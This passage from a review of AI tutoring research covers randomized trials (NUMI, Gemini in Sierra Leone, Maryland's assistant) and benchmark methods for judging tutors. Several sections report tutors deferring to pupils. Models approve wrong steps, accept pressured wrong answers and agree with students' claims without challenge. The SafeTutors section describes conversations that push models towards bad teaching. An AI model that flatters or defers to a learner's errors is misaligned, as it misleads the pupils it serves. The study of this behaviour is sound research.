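A second experiment in the same district came closer to testing this. For *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) built a practice program, NUMI, and tried it with nearly 7,000 pupils during one mathematics lesson in March 2026. All the pupils had the same videos, problems and worked solutions, and half also had an AI tutor. The Khanmigo trial lacked this comparison.

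Pupils without the tutor saw the worked solution when they made a mistake. When pupils with the tutor made a first mistake, it automatically started a conversation. It named the likely misconception and went through the solution, asking a question at each step. After later mistakes, the program alternated between this kind of conversation and the plain worked solution. The Khanmigo paper describes the experiment as requiring some pupils to use the tutor after mistakes, but a "Skip" button was always available.

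The program required a randomly chosen half of the pupils to give three correct answers in a row before moving on. The researchers hoped that this rule would give pupils a reason to pay attention to the help, because those who got one answer from the tutor would still have to solve the next problem themselves.

Pupils with both the tutor and the rule had an average of 2.3 of these conversations in the lesson, and 42% typed at least one substantive message about the mathematics. After a mistake, their next attempt was 8.5 percentage points more likely to be correct than that of pupils who had the rule but no tutor, whose rate was 31.7%. They needed about one fewer attempt to get back to a correct answer, but took nearly three minutes longer. These comparisons are imperfect because the tutor also affected which pupils made mistakes. Some of the early advantage probably came from a separate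 button that offered a hint before the first attempt.

The test a week later gives better evidence of learning, because pupils took it without the tutor. Among pupils with the three-in-a-row rule, 40.2% of those who had used the tutor correctly answered the type of question they had practised first, compared with 37.0% of those who had not. The difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.065), and it was the most favourable of several results. Oreopoulos and colleagues focus on the first type of question because many pupils never reached the second exercise, especially those the tutor had slowed down. On a matching question from a topic they had not practised, the two groups did equally well. Without the rule, pupils with the tutor did no better on the test than those without it.

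Among pupils without the tutor, the rule raised the share who got three correct answers in a row on the first exercise from 30% to 58%, but it did not raise their scores a week later. Some pupils may have got three in a row through repetition or lucky guesses.

Help that starts automatically can get far more pupils to work with a tutor, at least for one lesson in which researchers supply the headphones and the teacher's script. This experiment doesn't show whether pupils would still read the explanations in the twentieth lesson or click "Skip" instead.

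### A reading tutor that children rarely opened

In Tennessee, pupils still in the remedial sessions practised on Khan Academy for about 38 minutes a week but ignored Khanmigo. *Access is Not Enough* (Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, 2026) reports a more basic problem with an AI reading tutor for younger children, many of whom never opened it.

The researchers ran two randomized trials, one with 174 children in after-school clubs and the other with 181 children during the school day. Some children worked alone, and others worked in small groups with a person who encouraged them and fixed technical problems but did not teach reading. This person was a staff member in the clubs and an older pupil who was good at English in the schools. All the children were supposed to have at least two 30-minute sessions a week.

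| | After-school clubs | During the school day |
|---|---|---|
| Children working alone who ever used the tutor | 60.7% | 53.3% |
| Their average use per week, including those who never used it | 2.2 minutes | 5.2 minutes |
| Extra use per week with a person's support | 1 minute | 4.4 minutes |

Children with support used the software more, even though their sessions set aside only 15 minutes for it and the rest for conversation. They also read 71% more stories a week in the clubs and 80% more in the schools. These percentages are large only because the baseline was so low. In the clubs, the number rose from 0.28 stories a week to about half a story. Over the whole study, support added about 22 minutes of use per child in the clubs and 98 minutes in the schools, and reading scores did not improve.

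The study therefore provides very little evidence on whether the reading tutor works. The company behind it recommends at least 30 minutes a week, but as Carly Robinson says in Chalkbeat's *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem*, "We never really got close enough to the dosage needed to find out." In most weeks, children didn't log on at all. When they did, they stayed for a reasonable time, about 13 minutes a week in the clubs and 26 in the schools.

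Adults may have contributed to the low use as much as the children did, since seven-year-olds don't usually decide how to spend a reading lesson. Chalkbeat reports that the researchers don't know why use was so low, and that teachers may have given children other, possibly better, work. Among children working alone, those who used the tutor tended to be better readers already and were less likely to receive special education. Teachers may have deliberately kept some children off the software because they judged that it didn't suit them, but the tutor still mostly did not reach the children who most needed extra reading practice. Use can be much higher when a teacher builds the lesson around the tutor, as happened with Gemini in Sierra Leone.

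## Course deployments in Sierra Leone and Maryland

Two randomized trials in autumn 2025 tested language models in ordinary courses and had opposite results. In Sierra Leone, mathematics teachers planned lessons around Google's Gemini, most pupils used it for at least 12 hours, and test scores rose. At the University of Maryland, instructors switched on an optional study assistant. Only about 15% of students used it, but grades in those courses were lower than in courses without it.

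### Lessons built around Gemini

Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes the first trial, held in 12 government-supported schools in Port Loko District. It enrolled 1,763 pupils aged 13 or older, in 48 seventh- and eighth-grade mathematics classes. The researchers randomly chose 24 classes to use Gemini in two of their four weekly lessons for eight weeks, or 12 hours in all. The other 24 had their usual lessons.

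The pupils used Guided Learning, a Gemini feature meant to build understanding through questions instead of giving answers. It came out of the same work at Google as LearnLM, the model used in the Eedi trial. The researchers locked the pupils' accounts to this feature so nobody could switch to an ordinary chat.

Teachers had a day of training before they knew which of their classes would use Gemini. They learned to give each lesson four parts:

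1. The teacher introduces the topic and checks what pupils already know.
2. Pupils work on it in pairs with Gemini.
3. The class discusses what the pairs have learned.
4. The teacher sums up the main points.

Before the lesson, the teacher wrote an opening message for pupils to type. It could mention their grade and that they lived in Sierra Leone, so Gemini would pitch its replies at the right level. The teacher also wrote the beginnings of useful questions on the board. One pupil in each pair typed while the other took notes and helped think, and they swapped roles the next lesson.

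With this arrangement, pupils did not have to decide to open a chat or think of a first question. Having to do both may have kept Khanmigo's use low in Tennessee. Of the 871 pupils in the Gemini classes, 69.0% reached 12 hours of use, and the classes averaged about 15 hours. Google had expected much less, because voluntary use of new educational tools is often around 5%. Gemini was part of the lesson, so any pupil who came to class counted as using it. The hours come mainly from attendance records and include time spent watching a partner type.

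### Who gained in Sierra Leone

Oxford MeasurEd, a research consultancy, wrote the tests and scored them without knowing which classes had used Gemini. Half the questions covered the term's topics, and the rest covered broader or earlier material. After adjustment for starting scores, pupils in the Gemini classes scored 0.258 SD higher than the control group. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.027 to 0.488, so the true effect could be very large or close to zero.

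Adjusting for starting scores matters because the Gemini classes started about 0.17 SD behind. Comparing only final scores gives a difference of 0.216 SD, which is not statistically significant, while comparing improvement gives 0.317 SD. The adjustment is standard practice, and all three methods favour Gemini, but the size of the effect is less certain than the adjusted figure alone suggests.

*Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026), Google's announcement of the results, equates the gain with 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical learning. That conversion assumes that pupils in low- and middle-income countries usually gain about 0.15 to 0.21 SD in a year. The control classes in this trial gained even less, an average of 0.007 SD over the term. The gain therefore equals so many years in large part because pupils learn so little in ordinary lessons.

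Pupils with higher starting scores gained more. The estimated effect was 0.25 SD for a pupil with an average starting score, and it rose by 0.195 SD for each SD above that. A pupil who started one SD above average would gain about 0.45 SD, and one who started one SD below would gain about 0.06 SD.

The results also differed by grade, which Google reports only in an appendix. Eighth-graders gained about 0.35 SD, while seventh-graders scored 0.08 SD lower with Gemini than without it. The seventh-grade result is statistically significant, but it comes from only 16 classes, too few to be confident that Gemini did any harm. This pattern may partly overlap with the previous one, because both grades took the same tests and the eighth-graders presumably knew more mathematics at the start.

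In Google's results, pupils at the lowest reading level gained about as much from Gemini as the others did. This gives little support to Google's suspicion that weak reading is one of the barriers for pupils who start behind. Working in pairs may have helped the weaker readers, because only one pupil in each pair needed to be able to read the screen.

### What the pairs and Gemini wrote

The pupils and Gemini exchanged 113,344 messages in 7,421 conversations, or about 15 messages in each. Scaffolding questions made up 76.4% of Gemini's messages and direct solutions made up 2.1%, so Gemini rarely gave away answers. Most of the rest seem to have been greetings or clarifications.

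Pupils did not often try to get answers. Conversations in which they mainly wanted a solution accounted for 5.0% of all messages, compared with 91.4% for those in which they were trying to build understanding or skill. The solution-seeking share was 25.1% in the first week but below 7% in every week from the third onwards. Pupils may have learned that asking for answers didn't work, or teachers may have got better at writing the opening messages.

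Another Gemini model sorted the messages, so Google's software was in effect evaluating itself. The figures for pupils also give more weight to long conversations, because a pair that asks for an answer, gets it and stops adds only a few messages to the total. Ghahramani concludes that the questions ensure "the cognitive heavy lifting remains with the student", but students can answer a good question with a guess, as they often did with Khanmigo. Pupils shared devices, so the researchers couldn't match conversations to individual test scores or check whether pupils who answered more of Gemini's questions learned more.

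### From assignment to use

The gain of 0.258 SD is an intention-to-treat effect. A rough estimate for pupils who reached the intended 12 hours comes from dividing it by their share of the group:

effect of reaching 12 hours = 0.258 ÷ 0.690 ≈ 0.37 SD

Google reports 0.380 SD from a fuller calculation, with an interval from 0.040 to 0.719. The fuller calculation covers only pupils who took both tests, which probably explains the small difference.

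The division assumes that being in a Gemini class raised scores only by getting pupils to 12 hours. Under that assumption, a pupil who stopped at 11 hours gained nothing, which is hard to believe. Suppose instead that the 31% who fell short gained an average of 0.15 SD. They would account for 0.31 × 0.15 ≈ 0.05 SD of the overall effect. That leaves about 0.21 SD for the pupils who reached 12 hours, whose average gain would be only 0.21 ÷ 0.690, or about 0.31 SD.

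Google also gives an effect of 0.016 SD per hour, which assumes that every hour helps equally. On that assumption, 12 hours would add 0.19 SD, half of the 0.380. Both figures come from the same test results, so the gap between them shows how much the estimate depends on the assumption. Both take the difference between the Gemini and control classes and spread it over the amount of use, so they don't support Google's statement that the more pupils used Guided Learning, the more they benefited.

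### The rest of the package

The chatbot was not the only difference between the Gemini classes and the control classes. Pupils in the Gemini classes also had tablets or computers, a partner, a planned discussion and a new activity that they were eager to do. One teacher described children who missed a session asking to "go and play with the lab". Some pupils may also have had extra mathematics. Google reports that several classes used Gemini for several hours a week more than the 90 minutes it had requested. The other two weekly lessons totalled only 90 minutes, so some of that use must have taken place outside the timetable.

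Many teachers taught both Gemini and control classes. Google argues that anything they carried over to the control classes would only make the measured effect smaller. That is true of good ideas, and one teacher reported preparing lesson notes with Gemini "almost every blessed day". But the effect would look larger if teachers put more energy into their Gemini classes or if control pupils felt left out. One teacher had to tell pupils who wanted to join, "Patience, patience. This is the first phase."

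Google, which makes Gemini, helped run the trial and led the writing of the report. Its charitable arm, Google.org, and the Gates Foundation supported the work. Several safeguards limited Google's influence. The researchers registered their analysis plan in advance, outside organisations collected the data and wrote the tests, and Fab AI, an education technology organisation, led the evaluation. The report also includes the unfavourable seventh-grade figures. Google's role probably matters more for how the results were interpreted, such as in years of progress, than for the scores themselves. The report attributes the gain to a whole approach in which teachers were as essential as Gemini.

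### Maryland's study assistant

The University of Maryland also tested its own product. Its provost, Jennifer King Rice, asked researchers to study the assistant before the university offered it to all 40,000 students, according to *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026). *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, reports the results. Rice is a co-author.

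The assistant ran on GPT-4o inside the university's course website. It used retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds passages relevant to a question and adds them to the model's prompt. The passages came from slides, readings and video transcripts that the instructor had selected. Instructors could also choose whether the assistant answered directly or guided students towards the answer.

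The researchers grouped 30 instructors who taught the same course or similar ones and randomly chose 15 to have the assistant. The trial included 2,379 undergraduates in subjects from English to biology.

| Outcome | Courses compared | Effect of having the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Final grade | Sections of the same course | −0.37 SD |
| Final grade | All courses | −0.29 SD |
| Views of course web pages | Sections of the same course | −0.37 SD |
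| Days active on the course website | Sections of the same course | −0.51 SD |
| Recorded participation | Sections of the same course | −0.90 SD |

A drop of 0.37 SD would move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 36th. The estimate for all courses is less certain and is not statistically significant at the usual threshold. Recorded participation consists of online activities such as discussion posts, quizzes and submitted assignments. Homework scores were no better with the assistant, and possibly worse.

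Students who were the first in their family to go to university had an estimated drop in grades more than twice that of other students, both in the same-course comparison and across all courses. The researchers found little evidence of differences between other groups. A single large difference among several comparisons could be due to chance, but a university would want to rule that out before offering the tool to everyone.

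Liu and colleagues found that 73.8% of students' requests to the assistant sought information, explanations or solutions, 11.3% concerned practice or test preparation, and only 0.7% sought feedback on the student's own work. *Students Got an AI Tutor Built for Their Class* (L O L G O P, 2026), a critical blog post about the trial, gives the total as 3,460 requests, so about 24 sought such feedback. The largest category is too broad to show how much cognitive offloading took place, because it includes both requests to explain a concept and requests for an answer to copy.

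### Could a tool that few students opened lower everyone's grades?

The most detailed criticism comes from Bartanen (2026), an education professor, in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* About 15% of students with access used the assistant, about 40% of those had only one session, and most of the use was in one or two science or technology courses. Only two instructors ended the term with the guiding mode switched on, so most users had something closer to a search tool than a tutor. Bartanen argues that such light use should have had almost no effect on average grades, so the large negative estimates are not believable as effects of using the assistant.

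The division from the Sierra Leone trial supports this. If the assistant had affected only the students who used it, its effect on each of them would be

−0.37 ÷ 0.15 ≈ −2.5 SD

An average student would fall below about 99% of the class after asking a few questions. The same calculation for recorded participation gives −6 SD, which is absurd. The 15% usage figure covers all the courses with the assistant, and use may have been higher in the same-course comparison. Even at twice that rate, the implied effect on users' grades would be −1.2 SD. Either the assistant also affected students who never opened it, or something else lowered the grades.

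Having an official assistant on the course website might have made AI seem acceptable and encouraged even students who ignored the assistant to use ChatGPT for their assignments. According to L O L G O P, grades were also lower among students who never used the assistant. This fits the explanation but is weak evidence for it, because 85% of students were non-users and the overall gap was unlikely to have arisen without them. A stronger case would require showing that students in these courses used other AI tools more than students in the control courses did.

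The assistant may also have displaced other course activity. Students who can ask when an assignment is due have less reason to look it up, and users of the assistant were more likely than non-users in the same courses to report asking their instructors fewer questions. But only 7.6% of the requests, or about 260, concerned finding things on the website or other practical matters. If half of the 2,379 students had access, that is one request for every four or five students over a term, which is too few to explain a drop of 0.37 SD in page views. Displacement also doesn't explain why students would skip quizzes and assignments, since the assistant could not submit these for them.

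Differences between instructors are a simpler explanation. Instructors grade students and decide how many quizzes and online discussions a course has. If those with the assistant happened to grade more strictly and set fewer online activities, both results would appear even if nobody had opened the assistant. With only 15 instructors in each group, and fewer in the same-course comparison, such differences could easily remain despite random assignment.

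An invented example shows how large a chance difference could be. Suppose average grades in sections of the same course typically vary by 0.4 SD from one instructor to another, and the comparison has ten instructors on each side. The standard error, which is the typical size of a chance difference between the two sides, would be

0.4 × √(1/10 + 1/10) ≈ 0.18 SD

A gap of at least 0.36 SD in either direction would then occur by chance in about one trial in twenty. If instructors vary less than this, chance is a less likely explanation for the drop in grades. Researchers could check by examining how the same instructors graded in earlier years and how many online activities each set.

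Together, these objections make it unlikely that using the assistant caused most of the drop, but they don't show that it was harmless. The researchers' wording has become slightly more cautious. The abstract of the October version, *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues, 2026), gave only the −0.37 for grades and suggested that a tutor "may displace engagement" with other activities. The newer abstract adds the −0.29 and replaces "displace" with "reduce". In *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers* (Palmer, 2026), Rice told Palmer, "We don't have clear findings from the study." The university has put the wider release on hold.

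### When instructors design the tool

In Maryland, most instructors left a ready-made assistant in its default mode. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) instead reports on AI tools that instructors designed for their own students, with technical help from the researchers. The trial involved 7,200 students in 55 classes, mostly in applied subjects such as statistics and data analysis. The researchers randomly assigned each class to start using the tools at once or a term later. The tools included Socratic coaches, exam practice and simulated clients for students to interview. Hamsa Bastani and Alp Sungu, who worked on the Turkish trial, are co-authors.

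Scores on exams taken without AI rose by 0.32 SD (interval 0.06 to 0.59). Engagement, measured from records such as attendance and homework completion, did not change detectably. The researchers compared each class with earlier runs of the same class, which removes the effect of lasting differences between instructors, such as how strictly they grade. They also left out classes whose instructor, curriculum or assessments had changed meaningfully. Leaving these out keeps the comparison fair, but could bias the result if the AI tools had led instructors to change their courses.

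Li and colleagues attribute their success to letting instructors design the tools. That is plausible, but the trial can't show that a ready-made tool would have done worse, because no classes received one. The teachers in Sierra Leone used a ready-made tool and still got a gain of similar size, though they decided what pupils would do with it. The common factor in the two successful trials may be a teacher who fitted the software into the course, more than the software's design.

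Barshay describes similar findings from a study of an AI practice program called Goblins. Teachers chose the problems, and half of 6,000 pupils in Arizona solved at least two a week. Only 6% of the pupils reached half an hour a week, so teacher control did not produce heavy use. Frequent users had higher test scores, but the study did not assign use at random.

### Two very different courses

| | Sierra Leone | Maryland |
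|---|---|---|
| Learners | Seventh- and eighth-graders, aged 13 or older | Undergraduates |
| Teacher's role | Planned the lessons, wrote opening messages and led discussion | Chose course materials and usually kept the default mode |
| How learners used it | In pairs, during lessons | Whenever they chose |
| Usual kind of reply | A question | A direct answer |
| Use | 69.0% reached 12 hours | About 15% used it at least once |
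| What it displaced | Up to half of ordinary mathematics lessons, or more in some classes | Perhaps visits to the course website and questions to instructors |
| Measure of learning | A test from an outside organisation | Grades from the course instructors |

Nearly every row of the table, not only the teacher's role, could explain the opposite results. Students in pairs may keep each other working, and a partner can help when the tutor's question is confusing. Thirteen-year-olds in a supervised lesson have less freedom to ignore a tool than undergraduates studying in their rooms. Gemini also replaced lessons from which the control pupils learned very little, whereas Maryland's students already had instructors to ask and could use other AI tools. The same assistant might therefore help a lot in Port Loko and not at all in Maryland, even if teachers in both places used it equally well.

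The two trials differ in too many ways to show which difference mattered. To find out, researchers would have to change one thing at a time within the same kind of course. In Maryland, they could give every section the assistant in its guiding mode and randomly choose half of the instructors to build it into a weekly assignment. In Sierra Leone, they could add a third group of classes with the same four-part lessons, pairs and tablets, but with prepared problems and worked solutions instead of Gemini. If those classes gained 0.20 SD, most of the 0.258 SD gain would have come from the lessons rather than the conversation.

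## Benchmarks, simulated students and evidence of learning

Trials like those in Port Loko and Maryland take a whole term and involve hundreds of learners, so most researchers test AI tutors in easier ways. They ask people or language models to judge sample replies, or they have the tutor teach a simulated student. In *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, Adak and colleagues audited 88 studies of conversational tutors, most of them from 2022 to August 2026, to see how close such tests come to showing that anyone learned.

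### Five levels of evidence

The audit gives each study the highest level of evidence it reaches:

| Level | What the study has evidence about | Studies with this as their highest level | Studies at this level or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One part of a tutor, or a single reply | 12 | 88 |
| 2 | The quality of the teaching, as people or models judge it | 49 | 76 |
| 3 | What happens next, such as whether the student solves the problem | 17 | 27 |
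| 4 | Learning by real people | 9 | 10 |
| 5 | Transfer to new material, or memory after a delay | 1 | 1 |

The tutor that Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning is at level 3, because the only student solving the problems was simulated. The Harvard, Khanmigo and Taipei trials are at level 4. The only study at level 5 is the NUMI experiment in Tennessee, which tested pupils a week after their lesson.

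A high level means that researchers measured learning, whether or not they found any. Ruffle&Riley is at level 4 although its users learned no more than people who just read the lesson, and the best result in the NUMI experiment narrowly missed statistical significance. The levels also don't rank study quality, so a careful study at level 2 can be better than a weak one at level 4.

The audit found no measure of human learning for 78 of the 88 tutors, but this does not mean they failed to teach, since many of the studies never set out to show learning. There is no particular reason to run a classroom trial for a paper that introduces a way to estimate what a pupil knows, or that tests simulated students. Of the 62 studies with an explicit teaching policy, such as a rule for when to hint and when to explain, 10 measured human learning (16%). The same 10 make up 29% of the 34 that reported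 some outcome for the learner or the task. The audit is also incomplete. It omits the Turkish, Eedi and Sierra Leone trials, for instance, though adding all three would only raise the overall share from 11% to 14%. *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026), which came out after the audit's cutoff, found that a Socratic tutor that stepped in after each error improved learning of the practised skills.

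The audit also checked whether each study combined the parts of an adaptive tutor and reported an outcome. An adaptive tutor has to estimate the learner's state (what they know, misunderstand or want), use that estimate to choose its next action, and follow a teaching policy. Twenty studies estimated the learner's state, 14 of those used the estimate to choose an action, and only 9 of those also had a teaching policy and a reported outcome.

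By the audit's coding, only one of those nine measured human learning. That one, the Taipei Python course, used the estimate to choose the next problem but not to adjust the chatbot's replies. So the audit contains no evidence that people learn more when a tutor adjusts its conversation to an estimate of what they know, which is one of the main selling points of AI tutors. Giving a model the estimate may not be enough to make it adapt its replies. Adak and colleagues cite a test in which models' replies changed little when information about the student's errors changed.

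### Three replies to one mistake

More than half of the 88 studies stop at level 2, where everything depends on how people or models score the teaching. Suppose a pupil is solving 3x + 5 = 20 and writes 3x = 25, having added 5 instead of subtracting it. Here are three possible replies:

- **A:** "Not quite. Look at what you did with the 5. What would undo adding it?"
- **B:** "Not quite. Subtract 5 to get 3x = 15, so x = 5."
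- **C:** "Nearly there! Check your working again."

MRBench, a collection of 192 tutoring conversations, has human labels for eight qualities of a tutor's reply. Three of these are tone, coherence and how human the reply sounds. The other five would give roughly these results:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notices the mistake | Yes | Yes | Vaguely |
| Locates it | Yes | By implication | No |
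| Guides the pupil | Yes | No | No |
| Gives the pupil a clear next step | Yes | No | Barely |
| Keeps the answer back | Yes | No | Yes |

Reply A does well on all five. Reply C leaks nothing, but only because it contains no help, so a test that measured only leakage would rate it as highly as A. TutorMoments, a benchmark from the research institute Ai2, avoids a similar problem. Half of its test moments require scaffolding and half require pushing the student harder, so a tutor cannot do well by always doing the same thing.

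*MathTutorBench* (2025) scores open-ended replies with a reward model, a program trained to tell expert teachers' replies from novices'. It would probably score A higher than the other two, but a developer can't tell from a single score what to fix. The paper found that skill at solving problems did not translate directly into good teaching, and that simple questioning strategies began to fail in longer conversations.

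*TutorBench* (2025) has a separate checklist for each example. Scale Labs, which publishes the leaderboard, reports that the benchmark has 1,490 examples in six subjects and that over half include an image, such as a photograph of handwritten work. Each checklist has 3 to 39 criteria. For the pupil above, these might include "points to the step with the 5" and "does not state that x = 5". A checklist gives much more useful feedback than a single score, but someone has to write all 15,220 criteria.

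The scores published with these benchmarks in 2025 are a poor guide to today's tutors because companies have since replaced the models tested, but the scoring methods are less outdated.

### Can a model judge teaching?

Most benchmarks use a language model as the judge. Researchers check the judge by having people label some of the same replies, but simple agreement can be misleading. If 90% of replies leak nothing, a judge that never reports a leak will agree with people 90% of the time. A common measure called kappa subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

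kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

For the judge that never reports a leak, chance agreement is also 90%, so its kappa is 0. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1.

Another approach is to test the judge on conversations with known faults. In *SIT-Eval*, Mussabayev, Zavertyaev and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 500 tutoring conversations in which the tutor deliberately followed or broke a set of 12 rules, split evenly between the two. Three experts reviewed 100 of the conversations and found fewer than 1% of the items faulty. The same model then judged the conversations and was right 84.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

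Its accuracy varied a lot between rules. It was right 100% of the time about whether the tutor responded well to the student's emotions and 99% about whether the tutor stayed on the subject, but only 77% about whether the tutor revealed too much and 72% about whether the tutor explained things suitably. It was also too strict, wrongly reporting a broken rule about 2.4 times as often as it missed one.

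An accuracy of 77% may sound acceptable, but it can hide most of the difference between two tutors. Suppose the judge is equally accurate on good and bad replies, and one tutor reveals too much in 10% of its replies. The judge will report a rate of

0.10 × 0.77 + 0.90 × 0.23 ≈ 28%

The second tutor reveals too much in 20% of its replies, twice the first tutor's rate. Its reported rate is about 34%, only slightly higher than the first tutor's reported rate.

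People and models probably disagree about leakage partly because the boundary is unclear. "Subtract 5 from both sides", for example, gives away the only step the pupil got wrong, but not the value of x. Clear definitions help. For *EduFair-Bench*, a test of unequal treatment, Zhao, Radmehr and colleagues (2026) had three researchers refine the scoring rules over four workshops. On 180 tutor replies, agreement between the model and the researchers then ranged from 0.79 to 1.00 across criteria. But the researchers had helped write the rules, so classroom teachers might agree with the model less often.

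### What can go wrong with a simulated student

A developer can use a simulated student to replay the same moment hundreds of times, changing only the tutor's reply, without wasting a child's time on bad replies. But Adak and colleagues describe several faults in simulated students that can make a tutor look better than it is.

One fault is false confusion, where the simulated student says "I don't get it" but has no particular gap in its knowledge, so almost any explanation appears to work. Another is leaked knowledge, which made Raphael, the simulated third-grader, suddenly subtract correctly. If the student responds to reply C above with "Oh, I should have subtracted 5!", the tutor gets credit for something the model already knew.

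A third fault arises when the student and the judge are the same model or closely related ones. Both may favour long, polite, well-organised explanations, so training a tutor to do well with both may only teach it to write that way. In *SIT-Eval*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the student, the tutor and the judge in the conversations used to check the judge. It was then one of the two best tutors in the benchmark, where Claude was still the judge. The result could be fair, and Mussabayev and colleagues acknowledge the possible bias, but a judge from another company would make it more convincing.

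Researchers can sometimes test for this kind of problem. *EducationQ* (Shi, Liang and Xu, 2025) measured a simulated student's "learning gains" with different models as teachers, and the best teacher was the same model as the student. The researchers then tested three of the teachers with two other models as the student. The teachers ranked in the same order each time, so familiarity between teacher and student doesn't seem to explain the result. "Learning" is still a generous word for these gains, because the student retook the same questions with the teaching conversation in its context.

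### Simulated students compared with real pupils

In *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026) used about 1,900 real chats between pupils and human tutors on Eedi. They gave each simulated student a conversation up to one of the tutor's messages, had it write the next reply, and compared this with the pupil's actual reply. The simplest student was GPT-4.1 with instructions to behave like a real pupil, slightly adapted from those used by Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues. Another was Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model that the researchers had trained on pupils' messages. A third, again GPT-4.1, was given a summary of the pupil's behaviour in the whole conversation, which included information about the replies it had to predict.

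| How often the simulated student matched the pupil | GPT-4.1, instructions only | Llama 3.1 8B, trained on pupils' messages | GPT-4.1 with the cheat sheet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind of message, such as an answer or a question | 50% | 68% | 51% |
| Right when the pupil was right, wrong when the pupil was wrong | 59% | 58% | 68% |
| Same error, when the pupil made one | 2% | 5% | 19% |

The 59% for GPT-4.1 with instructions only overstates how well the model imitated pupils, because both mostly gave correct answers. When a pupil made an error, the model almost never made the same one.

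The prompted model also didn't write like a pupil. Real pupils averaged 4.1 words per message, while a prompted model given a sample conversation averaged 10.9. When a tutor invited one pupil to enter an answer, the pupil wrote "yes", and a prompted model wrote "Yes, thanks — I'll enter D." Prompted students also asked for information too often and went off the subject too rarely. The trained model sounded more like a pupil, but its messages were too short, at 2.3 words on average. It seldom made typing mistakes, and the different pupils it simulated sounded much the same.

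Matching a particular pupil's next message is a very hard test, since the same pupil might answer differently on another day. Nobody knows the highest score a perfect simulation could get, so the 2% doesn't by itself prove the model's errors were unrealistic. The excess of correct answers is more worrying, because a tutor trained on such a student gets little practice with pupils who are stuck.

The comparison also doesn't show whether simulated students respond realistically to better or worse teaching, which matters most when they are used to train tutors. Researchers could test this by giving simulated students the same hints and chats as in the Eedi trial, where human tutors' lead over prepared hints shrank from 26 points on the retry to about 5 on the next topic. If the lead stayed at 26 points on the next topic, the simulated students would be learning far too easily.

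### Agreeing with a wrong answer and misreading an error

A tutor may accept a wrong answer because it misses the mistake, or because it recognises the mistake but defers to the pupil. These faults need different remedies. A test can distinguish them by presenting the same wrong answer twice, once neutrally and once with pressure, such as a claim that the answer came from the teacher's notes. If the tutor rejects the neutral version but accepts the pressured one, it is deferring to the pupil.

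Any such test also needs correct answers, but a tutor that approves everything will do perfectly on those. *TutorGym* (2025) tested how well models from 2024 judged individual steps in pupils' work. In one set of mathematics lessons, Claude 3.5 Haiku approved 81% of the correct steps but also 75% of the wrong ones. Current models are much better at mathematics, so those rates are out of date, but a single average would hide the same bias towards approval in a newer model.

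A judge that focuses mainly on the quality of the wording may miss this. *Large Language Models Approach Expert Pedagogical Quality in Math Tutoring* (2025) cites earlier work in which models gave feedback that seemed appropriate but misjudged whether the answer was wrong.

A tutor can know that an answer is wrong and still misread the reason. The pupil who wrote 3x = 25 may have slipped and need only a hint, or may believe that a number keeps its sign when it moves across the equals sign and need an explanation. In *From Solver to Tutor*, Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) therefore score models on whether they find the first wrong step, give a valid reason for the error, and correct the solution. They found that leading models did well on tasks with checkable answers but struggled to apply teaching principles.

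Their test has two weaknesses. Language models wrote the incorrect solutions in it, and the comparison with Eedi pupils suggests that models are poor at reproducing the mistakes pupils make. Gemini 2.0 Flash both produced most of the teaching material and judged the tutors' replies.

### SafeTutors: correct answers as a harm

*SafeTutors* (Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues, 2026) treats poor teaching as a safety problem. (Hazra also worked on the audit.) In its example, a pupil solving 3x + 5 = 20 asks whether x is 2. A safe tutor suggests substituting 2 into the equation to check. An unsafe one correctly says that x is 5 and writes out the solution, which leaves the pupil nothing to work out.

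The benchmark covers 48 risks in 11 categories, in mathematics, physics and chemistry. The researchers took about 500 ordinary questions per subject and added a request that invites bad teaching, such as a demand for a shortcut, which produced 3,135 single questions. They also wrote 2,820 conversations of five to eight turns, in which the student starts with a normal problem and pushes increasingly hard towards one of the risks. Three language models judged each result by majority vote. Two doctoral students with teaching experience labelled a sample, and the paper reports a kappa of 0.76.

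The researchers tested GPT-5-mini and ten models with downloadable weights. All eleven are now well behind the best models. Every model had a harm rate above 60% in at least five categories on single questions and at least six in conversations. Larger models were not reliably safer. Within one family, the 72-billion-parameter model had a lower harm rate than the 7-billion-parameter model in 17 of 33 comparisons and a higher rate in 14.

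The paper's most striking figure is a rise from 17.7% on single questions to 77.8% in conversations. The abstract calls this a rise in "pedagogical failures", but it applies to only one of the 11 categories, the pupil's relationship with the tutor, which covers trusting the AI too readily, depending on it and becoming emotionally attached. The average rise across all categories was 6 to 11 points.

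Much of even that one rise may come from the design. The student in the conversations applies more and more pressure, which the single questions can't do. A conversation also contains more replies but gets only one verdict. If the judges fail a conversation for any one bad reply, and each reply has an independent 17.7% chance of being bad, the chance that a six-reply conversation fails is

1 − (1 − 0.177)⁶ ≈ 69%

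The tutor would look far worse without any change in its behaviour. In another category, false or misleading information, the average harm rate fell from 60.5% to 11.9%. A drop that large suggests the two sets of prompts differ in more than length.

GPT-5-mini is the clearest example of how a model can give accurate information and still teach poorly. In the conversations, the judges found false or misleading information in no more than 6% of cases in any subject. But its harm rate was between 85% and 92% in the category that includes accepting a student's claims without challenge.

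These failure rates come from questions chosen to cause failure, which would be far rarer in an ordinary lesson. The researchers kept only questions that GPT-5.2 classified as unsafe, and GPT-5.2 was also one of the three judges. In the audit's terms, the results are level 2 evidence. No pupils took part, so "harm" means a reply that learning researchers warn against. Giving a full solution counts as harmful, for example, although the AutoTutor experiments showed that students can learn well from explanations given outright.

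### EduFair-Bench: the same question from a different pupil

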